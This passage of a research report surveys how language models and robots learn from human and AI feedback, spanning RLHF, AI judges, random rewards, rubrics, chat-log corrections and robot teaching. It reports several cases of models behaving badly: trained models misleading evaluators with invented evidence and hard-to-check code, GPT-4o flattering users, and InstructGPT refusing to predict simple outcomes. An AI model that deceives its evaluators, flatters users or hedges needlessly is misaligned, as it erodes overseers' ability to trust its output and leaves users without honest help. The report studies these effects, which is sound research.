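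Neither study showed that ratings give a model new knowledge, and there is reason to doubt that they often could, because a rater who chooses between two answers cannot pass on a fact that neither answer contains. GPT-4's average exam score was about the same before and after human feedback, which fits this account.

Raters can pass their instructions on to a model, including unwise ones. When someone asked InstructGPT what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model learned to hedge like this because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

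### How a small majority becomes a rule

Ratings also narrow the range of what a model writes. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculated what happens when raters disagree. If a share p of them prefer an answer y to its only alternative, ideal training with drift penalty β gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p^(1/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for y. Suppose that two answers start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the first. With β = 0.1, the odds in its favour become (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives that answer 98% of the time. An 80% majority produces odds of about a million to one. Developers often use even smaller values of β, which exaggerate majorities further, though real training usually stops short of this ideal result.

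Exaggeration is useful when raters disagree only because of random error. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one widely used dataset, and researchers think much of this was random error. But exaggeration can make a model worse at solving problems. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that can only be solved with coordinates. If 60% of the preferred solutions in training used another method, the model might try that method again and again. They found that a version of preference training that preserves more variety improved results on difficult mathematics problems when the model had many attempts.

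### Whether the judge has to be a person

In one sense, Stiennon and colleagues had already replaced the rater, since a reward model scored the summaries during training. On news articles, their larger reward model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%). When people made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time.

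The reward model was much worse than people at recognising improvements that made a summary shorter, preferring them 62.6% of the time compared with 76.4% for people. Such a weakness can lead to over-optimisation. When the researchers trained summarisers very hard against an earlier reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using the same kind of Reddit posts. They trained one summariser on people's choices and another on a large language model's choices. Human evaluators preferred the summariser trained on human feedback to a baseline trained only by imitation 73% of the time, and the one trained on AI feedback 71% of the time. They had no preference between the two summarisers. For helpful conversation, the figures were 64% with human feedback and 63%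 with AI feedback. When the aim was to avoid harmful replies, evaluators judged 76% of replies harmless after human feedback and 88% after AI feedback.

For tasks like these, people still supply the standards, but they don't need to read each pair of answers. AI feedback works best where those standards are common enough for a model to have learned them. It is riskier where the judging model has the same faults as the model being trained, as Epoch AI's finding that models overrate their own work suggests.

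### Rewards that are random or wrong

If a judge is useful because it knows which answers are better, a judge that knows nothing should be useless. The improvement of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards is a striking exception. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, compared it with the effects of several other rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
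| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The exception was narrow. The gains largely disappeared in other model families and on the newer AIME 2025 test, where the weaker rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen's frequent use of Python code in its reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. After training, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards. This increase cannot easily explain the whole gain. If both success rates had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score from about 49% to 61%, around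 half of the improvement from random rewards.

They suggest that random rewards strengthen such habits because the training method stops any token's probability from growing by more than a fixed proportion, often 20%, in one update. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore gain ten percentage points, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random rewards would then favour whatever the model already tends to do.

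Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same model, the limit affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and removing it often led to improvement. They also saw gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, though training later became unstable. They argue that strong models benefit because most of their answers are right, so fewer wrong answers are rewarded by chance. This explains why random rewards harm a strong model less, but it explains less clearly why they would help it.

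Memorised answers are another possible cause, because Qwen's pretraining data probably included the MATH-500 problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random or wrong rewards make Qwen retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

Stored answers can't explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated problems. In one experiment, they replaced the text of every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised OLMo 2's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Training evidently strengthened some behaviour that the instruction brought out, since the model had no problems to solve and no information about which answers were right.

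The best runs can be misleading, however. In another experiment, 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, but one run, which rose from 13.5% to 80%, accounted for more than nine-tenths of that gain. Identifying that run would require testing the models on problems with known answers, and random rewards were supposed to make that kind of judging unnecessary.

Some of the reported gains also depend on a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's standard chat format lowered its accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the model could do without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning,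 it should at least raise scores more than a better prompt does.

In October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* still described the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. The results are strong evidence that feedback can elicit an ability without carrying any information about it. They don't show that human judgement is unnecessary, because they cover only mathematics and a few models that were ready to improve. Random choices between summaries would not have trained Stiennon and colleagues' models to write what readers wanted.

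### Expert judgement written down in advance

Between a person who reads every answer and a program that checks a number lies the rubric, a list of criteria that experts write once and a model applies many times. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped to write more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might award points for telling the user to seek emergency care, or deduct them for a dangerous dose. A model decides which criteria each answer meets, and the score is

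score = points earned / maximum possible points

Penalties reduce the points earned but don't count towards the maximum. Suppose a mathematician writes a rubric for the chatbot's explanation of why there are infinitely many primes. An answer gets five points for starting from a supposedly complete list of primes, and three for explaining why none of them divides their product plus one. It loses four for claiming that this number must be prime, a common mistake. An answer that does all three gets (5 + 3 − 4)/8, or 50%. A rater who simply preferred clear writing might have missed the mistake.

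Developers can use the same kind of score as a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. It did better than models trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark. The researchers had a language model write the rubrics using good reference answers. Rubrics written without such answers worked less well.

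With rubrics, people therefore contribute earlier, by writing criteria instead of grading each answer. An hour of a physician's work can guide the grading of thousands of answers, and the criteria can include knowledge that an ordinary rater lacks. But training usually adds the points into one number, which doesn't show which criterion the model failed. A rubric also covers only what its writers anticipated, so an answer with an invented reference can earn full marks if no criterion penalises it.

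### Learning to convince the rater

A model can learn things nobody intended from what its judge fails to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks with checkable answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged whether the output was correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

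| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
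| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, people were wrong more often than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after the models were trained than before, so their mistakes were not due to laziness.

The trained models' wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of these tests, while the untrained model's usually failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator's own tests found errors only in the untrained model's program.

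Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from the judge, not from reinforcement learning itself. A probe meant to detect the problem afterwards did little better than chance, although a similar probe had almost perfectly identified flaws deliberately planted in another model's programs.

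The evidence is limited to two models with about 7 billion parameters and to evaluators who worked under time pressure without help from other tools. The programming reward also came from automatic tests rather than people. Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators tended to run a few simple tests, so they used the two easiest tests in the dataset to imitate them. This makes the result more worrying for anyone hoping to avoid the problem by replacing human raters, because training on an automatic check with the same gaps also led the model to write incorrect programs that people accepted.

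### Users who reward flattery

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and validated their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

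OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the fault, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have blocked the release, and it gave more weight to the favourable results. Because the update combined several changes, nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Still, the episode shows why a user's approval is a poor measure of advice, since people rate an answer when they read it, often long before they find out whether it was any good.

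Persuading raters is a capability in this report's sense because its success rate can be measured under stated conditions. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the model's success rate at getting a wrong answer past a reader in three minutes rose from 41% to 65% after training on human ratings. Flattery is better described as a tendency. Pretraining text is full of it, so GPT-4o could presumably have flattered anyone who asked even before it was trained on ratings. The ratings probably made the model flatter people more often without making it better at flattery.

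It is harder to tell whether the models learned to persuade from people or already had the ability. The untrained models already misled readers fairly often, which suggests that training drew out an existing ability. But the trained models' programs passed tests that evaluators wrote later and that played no part in training, which looks more like a skill fitted to human habits. Researchers could test this by sampling many arguments for the same wrong answer from the untrained model and showing people the one that the reward model scores highest. If people accepted it as often as the trained model's argument, the ratings would have selected a persuasive style that the model already had. If they rejected it much more often, training would have taught the model something new about convincing people.

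## What models learn from conversation with teachers and users

Unlike a rater, someone who replies to a chatbot can explain what is wrong with its answer. The chatbot may use that explanation for the rest of the conversation and then repeat the mistake with the next user, because chatting does not normally change its parameters. Developers can make the improvement last by training the model on the conversation. Even then, the model may not learn anything that no model knew before, since many corrections only point out things it could have worked out itself.

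Most of the evidence comes from conversations between models, because people are slow and expensive teachers.

### A problem turned into a conversation

Psychologists use the term "social meta-learning" for the way children learn how to learn from other people. Cook and colleagues turned this into a training method in which a language model is the student and a frozen copy of it can be the teacher. They started with fixed problems, such as olympiad mathematics questions. The student saw only the problem and the conversation so far, while the teacher saw the correct answer or, for coding problems, the results of testing the student's program.

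The student first attempts the problem, and an automatic check marks the attempt. If it is right, the conversation ends and the student receives a reward of 1. If it is wrong, the teacher comments and the student tries again. A student that has not solved the problem after four attempts receives no reward. The researchers also discounted the reward over turns, which favours solving the problem early.

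The student has eight conversations about each problem. As in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, training favours the conversations that score better than the rest of the group, making everything the student wrote in them more likely, including its reactions to the teacher's comments. The student isn't rewarded directly for listening, but it will solve fewer problems if it ignores good comments.

A teacher also makes harder problems useful for training. Suppose a student solves a problem in 1% of its attempts alone and in 25% of its conversations with a teacher. If the student makes eight attempts alone, there is a 92% chance that all of them fail and leave it nothing to learn from. With eight conversations, that chance falls to 10%.

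Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on 2,000 mathematics problems through conversations with a teacher. For comparison, they trained another copy on single answers, with four times as many attempts per problem so that both copies wrote a similar amount. As in the similar experiment by Klissarov and colleagues, the copy trained through conversation did no better on first answers, but its lead grew with each comment from the teacher. It kept improving for up to ten turns, although its training conversations had stopped at four.

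A stronger teacher gave more useful comments during the test, but training with one made much less difference. This suggests that the student mainly learned how to use comments, rather than learning mathematics from the teacher.

### From mathematics to other tasks

The skill of using feedback carried over between subjects. In Cook and colleagues' study, a student model trained on mathematics did not write better programs on its first attempt, but it made better use of a teacher's comments on failed tests. Training on code likewise helped a student model use comments on mathematics.

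Klissarov and colleagues applied nearly the same method to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers. After several rounds of comments on hard problems in applied mathematics, the trained model scored nearly as high as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. One pair of transcripts suggests what changed. When a teacher pointed out an error, the original model repeated its answer, and after another hint repeated it again without any reasoning. The trained model changed its approach after each hint and reached the solution on its third attempt.

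With a teacher present, training on mathematics conversations also raised the model's average on three unrelated tests from 31.9% to 38.9%, while training on single answers left it unchanged. About two-thirds of the gain came from a set of linguistic puzzles, where the score rose from 42% to 56%. Scores on visual puzzles and competitive programming rose by three to four points.

Klissarov and colleagues then tried ten tasks in which the model acted step by step without a teacher. Its average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7, mostly because it got better at finding its way through mazes and sorting clues into groups. It improved less on the tasks closest to helping a person, gaining 3.2 points on finding out a user's preferences and 0.3 on recommending films. The model apparently became better at adjusting to what happened after each step, but this is weak evidence that it became better at interacting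 with people.

### Asking instead of guessing

People often reveal what they want a little at a time. To imitate this, one benchmark splits a problem into pieces, and a simulated user reveals one piece per turn. Cook and colleagues' original model solved 92.0% of the mathematics problems when it saw them whole and 62.7% when they came in pieces. Training on single answers raised the score on problems in pieces only to 63.7%, whereas training in conversation raised it to 69.9%. The conversation-trained model improved even though all the training problems had been complete from the start, but it still scored 24 points lower on problems in pieces than on whole ones.

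A good student would ask for missing information. The model was slow to learn this through reinforcement learning alone, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier stage called Q-priming. They collected conversations and replaced some of the student's wrong attempts with questions. The probability of replacement at turn t was 0.75ᵗ, or 75% at the first turn, 56% at the second and 32% at the fourth, so most of the questions came early in a conversation. To write each question, the researchers showed the model its failed attempt and the solution, and told it to ask an informative question. They then trained the student to imitate these conversations before starting reinforcement learning.

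After both stages, the model was over five times as likely to ask a clarifying question when it received a problem in pieces, and it made far fewer premature guesses. However, the simulated user revealed the next piece whatever the model said. A model could do well just by waiting, so the test doesn't measure whether its questions were useful. The ordinary mathematics problems provide better evidence, since the teacher could respond to questions there and priming also improved the results.

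Training with simulated users may not prepare a model for real ones, who can be vague, impatient or wrong. *UserRL* (2025), which trained models in eight simulated settings, reports that the improvements carried over to real users "in certain evaluations". Klissarov and colleagues worry that a model trained to accept correction might become sycophantic. Their teacher always had the right answer, so the student had less reason to learn when to disagree than it would with a teacher that was sometimes confidently wrong.

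### Doing without the teacher

Models trained in these conversations keep their skill at using help, but not what a later teacher tells them. Klissarov and colleagues say that turning such short-term gains into lasting knowledge is an unsolved problem. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of how to use comments during training to improve the answers a model later gives without comments.

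The student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the critic was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student answered a question, read the critic's comments and revised its answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these exchanges rewards good revisions, but a student can earn that reward by relying on the comments, so its first answers may not improve at all.

Song and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the student learns to give its revised answer in response to the original question, as if it had never needed the comments. Each revision gets the weight

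weight = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

If 20% of the first attempts are right and every revision is right, each revision gets a weight of 0.8. The usual method, which compares the revisions only with one another, would give each a weight of zero, so the student would learn nothing just when the comments were most helpful.

The other remedy trains the student to predict the critic's comments on its own answers, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. A comment contains many tokens, so the student can learn much more from a comment on a failed attempt than from a score of zero. The figures below are for answers given without comments. They are percentages, except for stories, which a model graded out of 10.

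| Test | Before training | Trained on single answers | Trained on exchanges | Learns its own revisions | Predicts the comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
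| LitBench (stories) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

On most tests, adding a critic to reinforcement learning did little on its own to improve first answers, although it was enough for one kind of puzzle. The new methods helped most on puzzles, where the training and test problems were the same type. On mathematics, they beat training on single answers by four to eight points.

The content of the comments mattered. When the researchers replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the student that learned from its revisions did worse. But the critic was about 30 times larger than the student and may have passed on methods the student had never learned. A yoked control, in which the student receives comments on another student's wrong answers, would test whether the comments need to address the student's own mistakes. If they worked equally well, the benefit would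 come from general advice.

A student can also learn to critique its own work by predicting a teacher's comments. Klissarov and colleagues trained their student, which couldn't see the solution, to predict the comments of a teacher that could. The student could then comment on its own attempts without a teacher, and it improved more this way than with a teacher that had the solution.

### Asking strangers about their photographs

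The largest experiment with real people predates today's chatbots. Over eight months, Krishna and colleagues ran an agent that asked questions under people's Instagram photographs, such as what kind of dessert was on a plate. The agent used the answers to train a model that recognises what is in a picture.

Earlier methods, known as active learning, choose the questions whose answers the model is least sure of, and assume that someone will always answer. Strangers on a social network don't have to. Krishna and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent for two things:

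R = α · R(interaction) + (1 − α) · R(knowledge)

R(knowledge) was high when the vision model was uncertain about the answer, and R(interaction) was high when a question resembled earlier ones that people had answered. α, a number between 0 and 1, set the balance between the two.

The agent asked 236,000 questions and received about 70,000 informative answers. Its response rate rose from 22% to 33%, close to the 37% that people achieved by rewording its questions. It learned to ask about materials and colours, and to avoid counting and "why" questions, which take more effort to answer. An active-learning agent asked about 275,000 questions but got only 30,000 answers, because it asked increasingly long and difficult questions, such as whether some tools were designed for a left-handed person.

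On new photographs, the socially trained model answered 39.4% of questions correctly, compared with 31.4% for active learning, a relative improvement of 25.6%. The two learned about equally well per answer received, so the advantage came from getting more people to reply. An agent rewarded only for replies got them even more often, but it kept asking easy questions about colours and the time of day, and its vision model did not improve.

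The answers also improved the model's accuracy more than the same number of examples from existing datasets, which raised it from 11.2% to 17.5%. This comparison favours the Instagram answers because the test photographs also came from social media.

The experiment shows that a model can keep what it learns from people, since nobody helped it during the test. The experiment also needed a lot of human supervision, with paid workers approving every question before the agent posted it. Each question began with a statement that it came from a computer science research project.

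### A game with live partners

Krishna and colleagues' agent asked for information directly. People also give feedback without meaning to, for example by writing "try again" or moving on to the next request. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn from such reactions alone.

The study used a game in which a paid player and a model saw the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The player had to describe three to five of them so that the model would select exactly those. A shape might look like a bat to one person and a lowercase "w" to another. The model didn't know how many shapes to select, so there were 1,023 possible selections. Players usually guided the model over several turns.

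After each round of games, the original version of the model read the transcripts and labelled each of the player's reactions as positive or negative, without seeing which shapes were correct. This works because a reader can often tell that a person is annoyed without understanding the task. The researchers then retrained the model to imitate the actions that had drawn a positive reaction. After six rounds of roughly 330 games each, the model completed 82% of games, up from 31% at the start.

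This is some of the clearest evidence that people's reactions can lead to lasting improvements in a model. The model had no stronger teacher, and the players were reacting to what it had just done. A player still guided it in every test game, so the result doesn't show how well it would do alone. The game is also much narrower than ordinary conversation, and researchers picked it partly because a model could learn it from little data.

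### Learning from chat logs

Companies that run chatbots have a far larger supply of reactions. In WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, about 27% of users' messages retry an earlier request and include some feedback, while only about 1% are praise. These figures come from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta study by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025).

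Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from such messages without ratings or a reward model. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. The method shows the model the complaint and checks how probable each token of the original answer would have been if the model had known about it in advance. Each token gets the score

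Aᵢ = log [ p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

where yᵢ is the token, x is the conversation before the answer and o is the user's reply. If the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "Yes" from 80% to 10%, the score for continuing is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes it less likely. "Yes" itself keeps a score near zero or above. An unrelated reply, such as a new sum to calculate, hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

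Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, with mostly small gains. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which tests answers to general requests, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a knowledge test. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding requests. Two versions of Olmo 3 gained about one point on AlpacaEval. The gains were smaller when conversations were chosen at random rather than for their feedback. The method also adapted quickly to an individual's preferences, but models played the users in those experiments.

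Jin and colleagues had the model use the objection to rewrite its answer, and then trained it to prefer the new version. They also included an important control, in which the model wrote a new answer without seeing the objection or its earlier attempt. A judge model compared the results with ChatGPT's original answers to real users, and GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval:

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval |
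|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without users' objections | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Answers rewritten using users' objections | 52.0% | 35.2% |

About 70% of the improvement with real users' requests, and nearly all of it on AlpacaEval, occurred without the objections. The model gained mostly from training on the requests and from a reward model that filtered out poor rewrites. Without that filter, even rewrites based on objections improved the results by only about three points. Ten people who compared answers preferred the trained model to the original 72.6% of the time, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objections from that of the rest of the training.

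Jin and colleagues also report a gain in reasoning, from 26.5% to 31.8% on average across four tests. Simulated users supplied the feedback by pointing to the step where a solution went wrong. This feedback still depended on human judgement, because people had marked the faulty steps for an earlier dataset.

Both studies of chat logs used conversations between users and ChatGPT, so neither shows what a model can learn from reactions to its own answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained other models on ChatGPT's answers and the users' replies, while Jin and colleagues had a Llama model write new answers but kept the users' original replies. Llama would learn little from an objection to a mistake it had not made, so these studies may underestimate how much a model can learn from its own users' feedback.

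| Experiment | Who responded during training | Responses to the learner's own output | Help available in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Model with the answer or test results | Yes | Yes |
| Klissarov and colleagues | Model with the answer | Yes | In some tests |
| Song and colleagues | Larger model | Yes | No |
| Krishna and colleagues | Instagram users | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Paid players | Yes | Yes, from a player |
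| Kleine Buening and colleagues | ChatGPT users | No | No |
| Jin and colleagues | ChatGPT users | No | In some tests |

There is evidence that a model can retain what it learns from people's responses. But the evidence that training makes a model better at using a teacher's comments within a conversation comes almost entirely from experiments in which the teacher is also a model.

Users may also reward the wrong things, as when ratings taught GPT-4o to flatter. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

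### Whether users' corrections contain anything new

Researchers disagree about how much models can learn from users' objections. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' feedback improved results on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones. They concluded that such feedback is a noisy signal to learn from.

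Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute the problem to the judges instead. They had models revise faulty answers with and without feedback. In one experiment, they introduced the faults, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. In another, they used 1,000 real complaints from chat logs, excluding matters of taste such as a request for a vegan recipe.

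| Faults and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted faults, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Even telling models only that an answer was wrong helped, though less than explaining how to fix it. So models can use real people's corrections within a conversation without special training.

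Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault, and showed both revisions to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For real complaints, it picked the fixed answer in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. It often picked the answer with better style. If the judges used by Jin and colleagues had the same weakness, that study's estimate of a 5.7-point gain from objections could be too low.

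The researchers speculate that judges miss these fixes because feedback contains information that is not in the models' weights. If so, models could not get it from one another, which would be the strongest reason to keep people involved. But the experiment supports this explanation only weakly. A judge may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it because it is distracted by style. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy as a judge also fell only from 88% to 72% on planted faults that it could not fix without feedback, so it still recognised most of the corrections.

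The figures for real complaints are less certain than those for planted faults. A model that had read the complaint decided whether each revision addressed it, which favours revisions written in response to the complaint. Its decisions agreed well with a human annotator's on planted faults (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The researchers also did not train any models, so they could not test whether a model would keep what it learned.

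A teacher that is a copy of the student can add only what the answer key or the tests contain. A person may know something the model doesn't, such as that a bridge closed this morning or that a company has renamed a product, and the model could clearly learn it from them. It is harder to show that ordinary conversations teach models general knowledge or skills that no model already has. Krishna and colleagues' agent learned things that were new to its own vision model, but they compared it with other training data, not with every model of the time.

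Researchers could test whether users teach a model things it could not learn from other models. They would collect corrections from users and keep those that experts confirm but that several strong models fail to produce in many attempts. They would then train one copy of a model on these corrections and another on the strong models' best attempts at the same questions, and have experts mark both copies' answers to new questions that depend on the same knowledge. If only the copy trained on the corrections improved, users would have taught it something the strong models could not.

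## What robots and simulated agents learn from people and from one another

Robots have a practical reason to learn from people that chatbots mostly lack. Each physical trial takes time, may break something and often requires a person to put everything back, so a robot can't make millions of attempts. A teacher can reduce the number of attempts a robot needs and occasionally enables it to learn a task it could not have mastered alone.

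### Ordinary people as teachers

Sophie's Kitchen was a video game in which people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to play it. The players could teach Sophie only by sending her a score between −1 and 1, which they could attach to a particular object, and she learned from the scores by ordinary reinforcement learning. All but one succeeded.

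However, the players did not use the scores as the algorithm assumed. It treated each score as a reward for Sophie's last action, but 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf, apparently to tell her to use it next. About 70% of the scores were positive, and most players favoured praise even early on, when Sophie was doing little right. Players also adapted to her. They sent more scores once they saw that scoring worked, and many stopped attaching scores to objects after noticing that it made no difference. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) describes follow-up studies in which human guidance improved Sophie's learning.

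Leonardo, the robot with the puzzle box, could combine guidance with its own exploration. Thomaz and Breazeal, in *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*, gave it two drives. An unfamiliar event raised its "novelty" drive, and Leonardo then set itself the task of causing the event again. Its "mastery" drive measured how reliably it could do the tasks it knew, and when this was low, it practised. Otherwise it explored. A teacher could suggest an action or point out an interesting result, which made Leonardo more likely to try the action or learn the result, but it could still do something else.

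Guidance produced a modest benefit in the experiment with nine teachers. Thomaz and Cakmak tested Leonardo from five starting positions. After guided learning, it could open the box from 1.6 of them on average, compared with 0.6 after learning alone. Leonardo usually came across one of the goals on its own within about a dozen actions, so the teachers mostly saved it time and focused its practice.

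Another robot, Junior, could poke and grasp objects, and had to learn what each action would do to each object. In *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Cakmak compared 756 systematic trials with examples chosen by 14 people. Rare results, such as a box opening, were about twice as common in the people's examples. One person put a ball in front of an open container, and Junior picked up the ball and dropped it in. A systematic search would have needed about 67,000 trials to find this, and roughly five of them would have worked. But the systematic trials also showed that a poke could tip some objects over, which 29% of the teachers never noticed.

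### A robot that asks, and a robot that tutors

A learner can also improve the teaching it gets. In *Why Robots Should Be Social*, De Greeff and Belpaeme (2015) had 38 people teach a robot with an animated face to classify animals. In each of 50 rounds, the teacher silently chose one of three animals and told the robot its category, and the robot guessed which animal the teacher meant. For half the teachers, the robot first looked at the animal least like those it knew and made a remark such as "This one looks interesting".

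These teachers chose the robot's preferred animal 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Their robots guessed correctly in 62.6% of rounds, compared with 56.6% for robots that made no requests. The difference is probably not due to chance (p = 0.03), but its cause is uncertain, because how often teachers followed the requests barely correlated with how well their robots did (a correlation of 0.09). The score also counted guesses made during the lessons about whichever animals the teachers had picked, so the two groups of robots did not take the same test. Robots that made no requests also learned, so at best the requests sped up learning.

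*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) describes a field study at two English primary schools in which one teacher trained a robot to tutor children. Under the training method, called SPARC, the robot proposes an action and carries it out after a short delay unless the teacher objects. The teacher can also choose actions herself, and the robot learns from all her decisions. The children played a game about food chains, and the robot had 655 possible actions, which included encouraging them, reminding them of the rules and moving an animal towards its food. The training took a little over three hours, during which the robot worked with 25 children.

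The robot then worked with 25 more children on its own. It used the same actions as its teacher, with similar timing but different frequencies. During the game, these children discovered more about which animals eat what than 25 others whose robot only gave instructions at the start. But neither they nor the children whose robot the teacher had supervised gained more on a knowledge test than this comparison group. Senft and colleagues concede that a hand-written or even random set of behaviours might have done as well. The teacher felt that her work got easier, but the share of the robot's suggestions she accepted was no larger at the end than at the beginning. She admitted rejecting some valid ones.

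### Taking over when a robot goes wrong

Most recent work on robots that learn from people concerns physical skills, and the person helps by briefly taking control. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to teach robot arms tasks such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard. The robot usually started with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practised, earning a reward only when an image classifier classified the task as finished. An operator could take over at any moment with a 3D mouse to correct the robot, which learned from these corrections as well as from its own attempts.

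Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training, after which the robot succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials. The operator supervised the training but had to correct the robot less and less. On three tasks, the researchers also trained a version without corrections and gave it 200 demonstrations to compensate. *PathTime-VLA* (2026) similarly compares another robot before and after it learned from corrections, but with only 20 trials per task, so its microwave result could be chance.

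| Task | Success without corrections | Success with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Memory card (Luo and colleagues) | 48% | 100% |
| Car dashboard (Luo and colleagues) | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan (Luo and colleagues) | 100% | 100% |
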